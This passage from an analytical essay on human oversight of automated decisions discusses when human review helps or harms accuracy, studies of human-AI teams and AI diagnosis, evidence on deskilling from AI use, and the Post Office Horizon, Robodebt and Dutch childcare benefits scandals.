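This is positive only when *r* ÷ *s* is greater than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If the machine is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The reviewer in the example is only six times as likely, so the review would help only if the machine were right less than about 86% of the time.

The same reviewer has a very different effect on different machines, if the two rates stay the same:

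| Right before review | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 120 | 47 | 773 |
| 800 | 80 | 53 | 827 |
| 900 | 40 | 60 | 880 |
| 950 | 20 | 63 | 907 |
| 990 | 4 | 66 | 928 |

In practice the rates would change. People probably overrule a machine less often after seeing it get 99% of cases right, so they would spoil fewer of its correct answers, but its few remaining errors might be harder to spot. The table still shows why a review that worked well five years ago may be doing harm now, even if the reviewer is no worse at the job.

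The reviewer could also do better by changing the machine's decisions only for definite reasons. Suppose that 30 of the 100 changes were based on a definite fact that the machine lacked, and 27 of those were right. The other 70 were based on a general impression, and 13 of those were right. If the reviewer made only the first 30 changes, the total would be 900 + 27 − 3 = 924. This example illustrates Meehl's advice about broken legs, and the judges who beat the bail algorithm may have been doing something similar.

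All of this assumes that every mistake is equally bad. If some are worse than others, the review in the original example is worth having whenever an error the reviewer corrects would have done more than one and a half times as much harm as one the reviewer introduces, leaving aside the reviewer's time. A law that requires human review can't ensure that the review meets this condition.

### Are people and AI better together?

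"When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful" (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination usually beat both. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%. The reviewer calculation suggests why. Someone who knows birds can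 often tell when the AI is wrong, but someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews has little idea which of the AI's answers to reject.

Combinations of people and AI tended to lose accuracy on decisions and to do better at creating something, such as a text or an image, though few of the experiments involved creating anything. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. AI has improved a great deal since, so it has presumably overtaken people at many tasks where they used to do better, as they did with the birds.

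People in the second group still gain from having the AI, since 69% is much better than 55%. The evidence favours using an AI imperfectly over not using one. The combination looks bad only when compared with the AI working alone, which is not an available option for many decisions.

### Diagnosis in 2026

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a test in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model simulates a panel of doctors discussing a case. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system decides what to ask about the patient's history, which examination findings matter and which tests to order, and updates its hypotheses as it goes. Most earlier medical AI examined all the symptoms and results at once. In the test, a second model held the case notes and revealed a finding only when asked, and the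 doctors used for comparison also had to ask for each finding.

Microsoft's AI diagnostic system was right in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. A version of the system that economised on tests scored 81% on the hard cases. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

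The first comparison is a little unfair to the doctors. They were generalists working alone, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist or a team. The journal publishes these cases because they are hard, so the 36% figure is weak evidence of how often doctors are right in an ordinary week. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary medicine, and the gap there is still 33 points, which is harder to dismiss.

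Both sets of cases were simulations, in which somebody had already examined the patients and written down the findings. A real patient may forget when the pain started or leave out how much they drink, and a doctor may learn something from how the patient walks in. EconoTimes notes that the scores don't show whether the system would improve decisions or patients' health in a hospital. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' assessments.

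Another *Science* paper from 2026 did use real emergency cases. OpenAI's o1 model outperformed doctors on them and on a range of other diagnostic tasks, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). The article suggests using such models for second opinions, especially early on, when doctors have little information. Rodman, a member of the research team, told NPR (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026) that the AI would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. His colleague Manrai said nobody involved thought the results supported replacing doctors. o1 dates from 2024, so it was already well behind the best models when the paper came out.

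A less favourable study, by Rao and others in *JAMA Network Open*, found that language models tended to settle on a diagnosis too early when several were still possible, according to M3 Global Research. This is a serious fault in doctors too. MAI-DxO's simulated panel, which keeps revising its hypotheses, may be less prone to it.

None of these three studies can show what happens when a doctor has the final say over such a system. If MAI-DxO did as well on real emergency patients, *p* in the rule above would be 80%, and a doctor who overruled it would have to be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a right one. Some doctors could surely manage that for some patients, for instance by noticing something the system had never been told. A generalist seems very unlikely to manage it for the *New England Journal* cases. The Swedish mammography trial, in which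 AI support helped radiologists find more cancers, is better evidence about practice because the patients were real.

### What accuracy does not settle

Suppose an algorithm correctly predicted that each of 100 defendants had exactly a 10% chance of committing a crime if released. Jailing all of them would prevent about ten people from committing crimes, but it would also jail about 90 who would not have committed one. No improvement in the forecast could settle whether a court should do this. Somebody has to choose the level of risk at which the algorithm recommends jail, and a judge who follows the recommendation defers to that person's values as well as to the forecast. A judge who is simply more lenient than the algorithm hasn't made a mistake about the facts, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants.

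The measure of success involves a similar choice. The hiring test predicted who would stay in the job. A manager who hires an applicant the test rated yellow because the applicant has been out of work for a year may be deliberately choosing a worse employee, but the decision would appear in the data as a bad override.

A machine's accuracy in individual cases is also a poor guide to what happens when everybody uses it. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. A good applicant who tries all three has a 0.8% chance of being turned away everywhere (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three instead buy the same program, and so all wrongly reject the same 10%, each employer makes better decisions, but 10% of good applicants are turned away everywhere, more than twelve times as many. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's "Algorithmic Monoculture and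 Social Welfare" (2021) shows with a mathematical model that employers can also end up worse off when they all adopt the same, more accurate algorithm.

Many human employers share the same prejudices, so their mistakes are related and the true difference would be smaller. One program is also easier to correct than the habits of thousands of managers, provided somebody notices the error.

The remaining objection is that judging someone by a formula is unfair because it treats them as a member of a group. Meehl thought this was confused, and *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, praises his defence of applying group statistics to individuals. Dawes, Faust and Meehl put that defence briefly in 1989, arguing that anyone forced to play Russian roulette once would choose a gun with one bullet over a gun with five, even though the event is unique and the odds come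 from many cases. They were right about prediction, and a person who forms an impression of an applicant is also comparing her with other people, only less openly.

In his 1979 paper, Dawes discussed an applicant for graduate study who complained that a university had turned her down without meeting her. She asked how they could tell what she was like. Dawes answered that they couldn't, and that they couldn't have told from an interview either. He thought it fairer to judge someone on several years of grades than on half an hour of conversation. But she may have wanted more than accuracy. An applicant who meets the people judging her can explain a bad year, correct a mistake in her file and ask for their reasons. A university could offer her all of that and still use a formula to make the prediction.

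## Does relying on machines weaken human judgement?

Several randomised trials have found that people learn less when AI gives them answers they would otherwise have to work out. There is less evidence that experts lose skills they already have, and some of it conflicts. The most famous studies of AI and thinking don't measure whether people lose ability.

The claim that relying on machines erodes judgement covers three possible effects. People may get worse at a task because a machine has been doing it for them. They may never learn the task because the machine was there from the start. Or they may put in less effort while the machine is running but remain just as capable without it. Lower effort is the easiest to observe, and people often take it as proof of lost skill.

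### From Thamus to the control room

In the story from Plato's *Phaedrus* that Postman retold, King Thamus complains that writing will weaken people's memory. He also complains that people will read about many things without being taught them, and will think they know more than they do. This second complaint could be right even if nobody's memory got worse.

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of automated industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate a plant because they think operators are unreliable, but leave the operators whatever tasks the designers couldn't automate. Those tasks usually include taking over when the automation fails.

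An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the process swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automation may perform like a beginner when it fails. Handling the failure takes more skill than usual, and he has trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy corrections.

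Bainbridge thought that knowledge of how a plant behaves would fade in the same way, since people recall best what they use often. She also noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Even a skilled operator doesn't have that time when taking over in an emergency.

She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. She suggested letting operators control the plant themselves for a short period each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. The most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would hardly ever get to practise on the job. Some operators didn't want to give up control, and at one plant she knew of, the night workers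 went back to manual control whenever no manager was there to stop them.

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, and it doesn't say how fast skills fade or how much practice would preserve them.

### Did AI make doctors miss polyps?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

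*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021, on some days but not others. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

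Sánchez, reviewing the research on AI and clinical reasoning in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. The study is a weak basis for a general conclusion because the researchers couldn't separate the effect of AI from other changes at about the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been hurrying, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent inspecting each bowel. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them.

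In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues think AI was making up for some of the skill the doctors had lost. But the rates would also have fallen both with and without AI if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

A Norwegian trial took the AI away again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

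| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work. If AI caused the Polish decline, it may therefore be temporary and end some time after doctors stop using AI, which would suggest reduced effort more than lost skill.

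The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, but the margin of error runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The inexperienced doctors had, on average, been in the study about 17 months longer by the last phase, so improvement with practice might have hidden a loss. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no decline in detection without AI over three years at a centre with AI in half of its examination rooms, but ordinary experience could also have made up for some loss in that time.

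### Flying by hand

Pilots have used automation for much longer than endoscopists have. In 2014 Stephen Casner and his colleagues reported on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and steer well, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

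Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found more problems with steering. In their 2016 study, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator, and long-haul pilots were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Long-haul pilots make fewer landings, so the result fits Bainbridge's account of skills fading without use. But neither team tracked the same pilots over time, and long-haul and short-haul pilots may differ in other ways.

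Casner's result matters more for the claim that relying on machines erodes judgement. A pilot who has lost track of the aircraft's position will struggle to notice that the autopilot is taking it off course. Spending time at the controls, as Carr suggests pilots should, would do little to help with this if a computer kept track of the route while they steered.

### Practising with the answers supplied

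Randomised trials are much better evidence than these comparisons because they can show that AI caused a difference. In autumn 2023, Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues tested AI with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute maths sessions in about fifty classrooms. Some students practised with their textbooks and notes, and others also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, but students who had practised with it scored 17% lower than the textbook group on a later exam taken without it.

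A third group used the same model, instructed to give hints rather than answers. They did even better in the practice sessions, and about as well as the textbook group in the exam. So the harm came mostly from letting students get the answer without working it out. Students with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, which supports Thamus's second complaint better than his first.

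Adults learning a skill for work show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. (The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

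The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Among those with AI, seven people asked it only conceptual questions and averaged 65% on the quiz. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and their members chose how to use the AI, so better learners may have been more likely to ask conceptual questions.

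Shen and Tamkin had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use it did anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record people's screens.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own after only 10 to 15 minutes of using AI. In their first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, with or without a chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, and people who had never had it solved 74%.

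That gap is probably too large, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the chatbot helped weak participants reach that threshold. When they repeated the experiment and tested ability beforehand, the figures were 71% and 77%. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, they were 76% and 89%.

People don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes, but the AI group had less practice and may also have lost patience. They skipped significantly more problems in the first and third experiments, but not in the second. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had little reason to persist once the help was removed. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

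In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. This gap may reflect differences between the people rather than a benefit of hints. People who had the chatbot but said they never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the group that was never offered one. Both groups had worked unaided, so the difference between them presumably comes from the kind of person who turns down help.

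This problem also affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). In that study, people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. The problem is even harder to avoid outside the laboratory. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming. A pattern of practice that the paper associates with AI was correlated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those connected with elite competitions. Strong programmers may use AI to practise more while weaker ones use it to practise less, or the competitions may select people who would have improved anyway.

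### Tutors that work

AI can also teach people skills. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a study of 274 people in which those who received maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures, which is a large effect. These participants still did the exercise themselves, whereas many of Bastani's students had the chatbot do the work.

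In surgery, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four studies with 268 participants and found, with low certainty, a slight advantage for AI tutoring over human experts. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. They compared only six doctors, using existing records, so chance or differences between the trainees could easily explain the result. Still, a machine that repeatedly points out polyps may teach a beginner what they look like.

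### Three famous studies

The research that made headlines in 2025 is weaker evidence than the trials. In "Your Brain on ChatGPT", by Nataliya Kosmyna and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 54 people wrote short essays while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third used neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. In the first session, 15 of its 18 members couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

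This is reasonable evidence that people made less effort, but they may still be able to do the work themselves. It is also unsurprising that they had trouble quoting the sentences if ChatGPT wrote them. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found the same thing with code. Immediately after a session, 48% of students who had used AI accurately recalled a line of their program, compared with 85% of those who hadn't.

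In a fourth session, Kosmyna's team had ChatGPT users write unaided and again found weaker connectivity. Only 18 people returned for that session, and half of them were switching from ChatGPT to no tools. Those nine were writing without help for the first time in the study, while the people they were compared with had already done it three times. The phrase "cognitive debt" in the paper's subtitle suggests that using ChatGPT harms people's thinking later, but the experiment was too small and too short to establish that.

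Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they used it. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in themselves reported more. The survey didn't test anyone's thinking. Someone who asks AI to reformat a table will be confident in it and think very little, which is sensible for that task.

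Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, with a correlation of −0.68. That is very strong for this kind of research, but it doesn't show that using AI lowered the scores. People who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. Younger people in the sample also used AI more and scored lower, and their scores may differ from older people's for many other reasons. Liu and colleagues, who themselves worry that AI erodes critical thinking, describe the evidence from Gerlich and Lee as largely correlational and Kosmyna's as limited by a small sample.

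### When is a lost skill a fair price?

Teachers had similar fears about pocket calculators. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies of calculator use. Students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average students even improved. In fourth grade, however, sustained use seemed to harm basic skills. American children at about that age are still learning to multiply and divide long numbers.

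These studies are reassuring about calculators, but the students in them were still having ordinary maths lessons. Students using a calculator also still have to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can do the whole problem, including the part the teacher wanted them to learn.

Even when people lose a skill, it may be worth losing. Hardly anyone now needs to extract a square root by hand, and students can spend the hours it took to learn on something else. People who object to every lost skill would have to object to writing, as Thamus does in Plato's *Phaedrus*. The loss is acceptable when the tool does the job better, is nearly always available, and does little harm when it fails.

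Colonoscopy shows how to work out the price. Suppose that AI lets doctors find adenomas in *g* more patients per hundred than they originally did, and that relying on it makes them find *l* fewer whenever it is off. If they have the AI for a share *a* of patients, the average change per hundred is

*ag* − (1 − *a*)*l*.

Patients gain overall if *a*, the share for whom doctors can use AI, is greater than *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*), where *g* is the rise in detection with AI and *l* is the fall when doctors used to AI work without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If *g* is 8.1 and *l* is the 6-point fall in the Polish study, patients gain overall when doctors can use AI for more than about 43% of them.

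But Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in those trials may already have been doing worse than usual without AI, because they had been using it on other patients. If their unaided rate had fallen by 6 points, AI's gain over their original rate would be only 2.1 points, and they would need it for at least 74% of patients to find as many adenomas as before. In the Polish data, doctors with AI found fewer adenomas than they had before it arrived, so if deskilling explains the whole decline, even using AI for every patient would not make up for it. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports more recent and more favourable evidence from over 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals, where AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill.

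A hospital can learn its own value of *l* only by switching the AI off now and then. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes regular "AI-off" assessments and defines a person's drift as the change in their unaided performance divided by the time between two tests. The paper tries the measure only in a computer simulation. Two tests also can't show whether a decline continues at the same rate. The Polish doctors' adenoma detection rate fell by about two percentage points a month, and at that pace they would have stopped finding adenomas altogether within a year.

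Averages are a poor guide when the person is there as a backup. An autopilot may be available for 99.9% of a pilot's flying hours, and by the formula it would then be acceptable for her to forget how to fly. But she is in the cockpit for the other 0.1%, when an error can kill everyone on board. Bainbridge's advice applies here, and the airline has to pay for practice that will seem wasteful in most years.

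Relying on a machine also does more harm than good when a beginner needs the skill to learn another one. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can do fractions, but a student who never understands them will struggle with algebra.

When a person's job is to check a machine, losing skill does harm even while the machine is working normally. For example, a reviewer might correct 40 of the machine's errors in every thousand cases and spoil 30 of its right answers, a net gain of ten. If lack of practice meant that she corrected only 25 errors, she would make the results worse by five. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study learned least about finding errors, the skill they would need to check an AI's code. Many of the people who check such code today learned by writing and repairing their own. Their successors may not get that practice, though this will matter less if machines become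 better than people at checking code.

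## What happens when institutions defer to machines?

A reviewer who is out of practice may miss an error she would want to catch. But in the best-documented scandals about automated decisions, many of the people in charge had good reason to know the output was wrong and kept acting on it. That fits the evasion claim, that relying on machines lets people and institutions shed responsibility, better than the idea that they trusted the machine too much.

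It is hard to tell from outside why an official defers to a machine. One who sends out a wrong demand for money may believe the computer, have orders to follow it, or find it convenient to have something to blame. Wiener could only argue by analogy that the last motive was common. Public inquiries have since compelled witnesses to testify and have read their emails, so researchers can now examine motives case by case.

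### The drawer and the screen

In September 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from a company that became part of Fujitsu. Postmasters run most branches as independent businesses under contract. At the end of each accounting period, they counted their cash and stock and compared the total with Horizon's figure. If the branch held £38,000 and Horizon showed £40,000, the Post Office treated the branch as £2,000 short and expected the postmaster to pay the difference.

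But the £40,000 might be wrong. Mr Justice Fraser's December 2019 judgment in the postmasters' civil case described several bugs in Horizon. In one of them, the screen didn't clear after staff recorded a delivery of cash, and pressing Enter again recorded the same cash again. In 2015 a branch at Dalmellington in Scotland recorded a delivery of £8,000 four times in this way, so Horizon showed £32,000 and £24,000 seemed to be missing. Fujitsu found that such duplicates had occurred at 88 branches over five years. An older bug sometimes stopped the terminals in a branch from sharing their records, so staff who entered a transfer on one terminal didn't see it on another and entered it again.

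The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that weren't real. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that the data was always accurate. It brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales from 2000 to 2013, while public prosecutors brought the cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The inquiry estimates that about 1,000 people were convicted in cases based on Horizon evidence, and that another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted. About 10,000 people are eligible for compensation. According to their families, 13 people took their own lives because of Horizon's false shortfalls.

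Some postmasters believed Horizon, at least for a while. Williams mentions that when a shortfall appeared, postmasters might suspect their own staff, or even relatives who helped in the shop. This was a painful kind of deference, because they were trusting an accounting program over people they knew well. Many others never believed Horizon and complained almost as soon as it arrived. They paid the shortfalls because the Post Office held them liable under their contracts.

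The Post Office's own staff are harder to judge. Williams found that a number of them, senior and not so senior, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the first version of Horizon could be wrong, but left the detailed evidence for a later volume. His finding covers both staff who hid what they knew and staff who may have sincerely trusted the system but were negligent in doing so.

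Jo Hamilton's case suggests that more than sincere trust was involved. She ran a village branch in Hampshire that appeared to be about £36,000 short. The Post Office charged her with theft, although its own investigator had found no evidence of it. It then agreed to accept a guilty plea to false accounting instead, provided that she repaid the money and did not blame Horizon. The full facts emerged when the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. A prosecutor with complete faith in Horizon would have had little reason to stop her from blaming it, since experts could have answered her complaints in court.

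Many innocent people had a strong incentive to plead guilty. Williams explains that their lawyers would have told them to expect prison for theft, and probably a suspended or community sentence for false accounting. Each guilty plea must then have looked like another correct result to anyone who trusted Horizon.

### Presumed to be in order

The law required courts to trust Horizon, at least at first. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) gives the classic statement of the rule: without evidence to the contrary, courts will presume that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time". Computers count as mechanical instruments.

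The law used to require anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. This rule was section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, as the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* explains. Parliament's repeal of the section took effect in 2000, just as the Horizon prosecutions were starting. The Law Commission, which advises on reform, had recommended the change partly because it thought that most computer errors are either obvious at once or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Horizon's worst bugs were not obvious and did not come from data entry mistakes, and to the Post Office their effects looked like dishonesty by postmasters.

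Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* says a defendant has to meet only a low threshold to rebut the presumption, after which the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was reliable. In practice, however, defendants needed records of the system's faults, which Fujitsu and the Post Office held. *Presumption that computers are reliable*, a briefing on the rule, calls the challenge frequently insurmountable when a large institution runs the system. Seema Misra's lawyers asked repeatedly for Horizon's data before her trial in 2010 and never got most of it. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

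This reliance does not require trust, because even a judge who had never trusted a computer would have had to start from the presumption.

The presumption has so far remained in force despite the scandal. In January 2025 the UK government opened a 12-week call for evidence on it, announced in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*. Computer Weekly reported that Sarah Sackman, the justice minister, criticised "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence. Later that year, after the consultation had closed, Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* still described the presumption as current law and called for urgent reform.

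There is a reasonable case for some presumption that computers work properly. Prosecutors use phone records and bank statements every day, and the ministry noted that proving each device sound could slow trials. But a court could keep the presumption and still require whoever runs a system to hand over its list of known faults. This rule would probably have exposed Horizon's faults within a few years.

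### Dividing by twenty-six

Australia's Robodebt scheme fits the worship argument much less well, because its central calculation was simple arithmetic. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits, some paid as far back as 2010. The Department of Human Services took the tax office's figure for a person's annual income, divided it by the 26 fortnights in the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight while claiming.

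Suppose, with simplified rules, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the claimant earns above $100. A woman works for half the year at $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. Then she loses her job, earns nothing for the other half, and correctly claims the full $500. The tax office records her income for the year as $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
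|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | $500 |
| Benefit due according to averaging | none claimed | $50 |
| Debt | $0 | $450 |

On $1,000 she would lose half of $900, or $450, and receive $50. By this calculation, she received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights and has a debt of $5,850, although she actually owes nothing.

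Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Suppose someone claims all year, earns $200 every other fortnight and reports none of it. He is overpaid $50 in each of those 13 fortnights, or $650 in all. But his average income is $100 a fortnight, which is within the limit, so averaging shows no debt.

The method works for people with steady earnings, but people on benefits often have unsteady ones. Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert who analysed the scheme for the royal commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it serves students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He said in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that when he first warned about the error in 2017, he had thought "they can't possibly have done that".

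According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. That is roughly $4,000 each. People could dispute a debt by producing payslips, but few keep payslips for six years. In effect, the department made the people it accused do the checking that its own staff used to do.

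### Who knew about Robodebt?

The royal commission, led by the judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the law. But the 2015 proposal to Cabinet indicated that the scheme needed no new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, told the commission he had understood that averaging was established practice. The commission rejected this evidence as "untrue", the Goulburn Post reported. Morrison has rejected the findings against him.

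Some department staff who handled the debts objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told senior managers in writing in 2017 that the debts were wrong. Staff like her did not trust the system but had orders to apply it.

Outside bodies objected too. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that tribunals rejected averaging in many individual cases. The tribunals didn't publish these first-level decisions, and the department didn't appeal against them. An appeal could have produced a public ruling on whether the whole scheme was lawful. By accepting each loss instead, the department could keep sending the letters.

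Stuart Robert, the minister in charge near the end, told the commission that he had private misgivings but defended the scheme in public out of loyalty to the Cabinet. Holmes found that he went well beyond loyalty by citing statistics about the debts' accuracy that he knew could not be right.

The computer did the division correctly, but people had chosen the faulty assumption and could have explained it in a minute, so this does not look like awe of technology. In her preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes found it remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality". She also criticised how far public servants would go to please ministers who wanted savings.

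Automation did make the scheme much bigger. Before Robodebt, officials investigated about 20,000 such cases a year. At its peak, the department was starting about 20,000 a week. Officials checking each case by hand could not have wronged hundreds of thousands of people by averaging their incomes, though they could have wronged some.

### The Dutch benefits scandal

The Netherlands used a more sophisticated system, though it may have mattered less. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and often demanded tens of thousands of euros back. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation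 of the scores.

An official in that position may well look for fraud because the score leads them to expect it. But the model only picked which families to examine. An all-or-nothing rule ruined them, because a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit. The tax authority read the law that way, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until 2019. A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021.

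### Do officials follow the score?

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested how people in this position use advice in "Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making" (2023). In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants saw a prediction of how well each teacher would perform, then made imaginary decisions about the teachers' contracts. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert.

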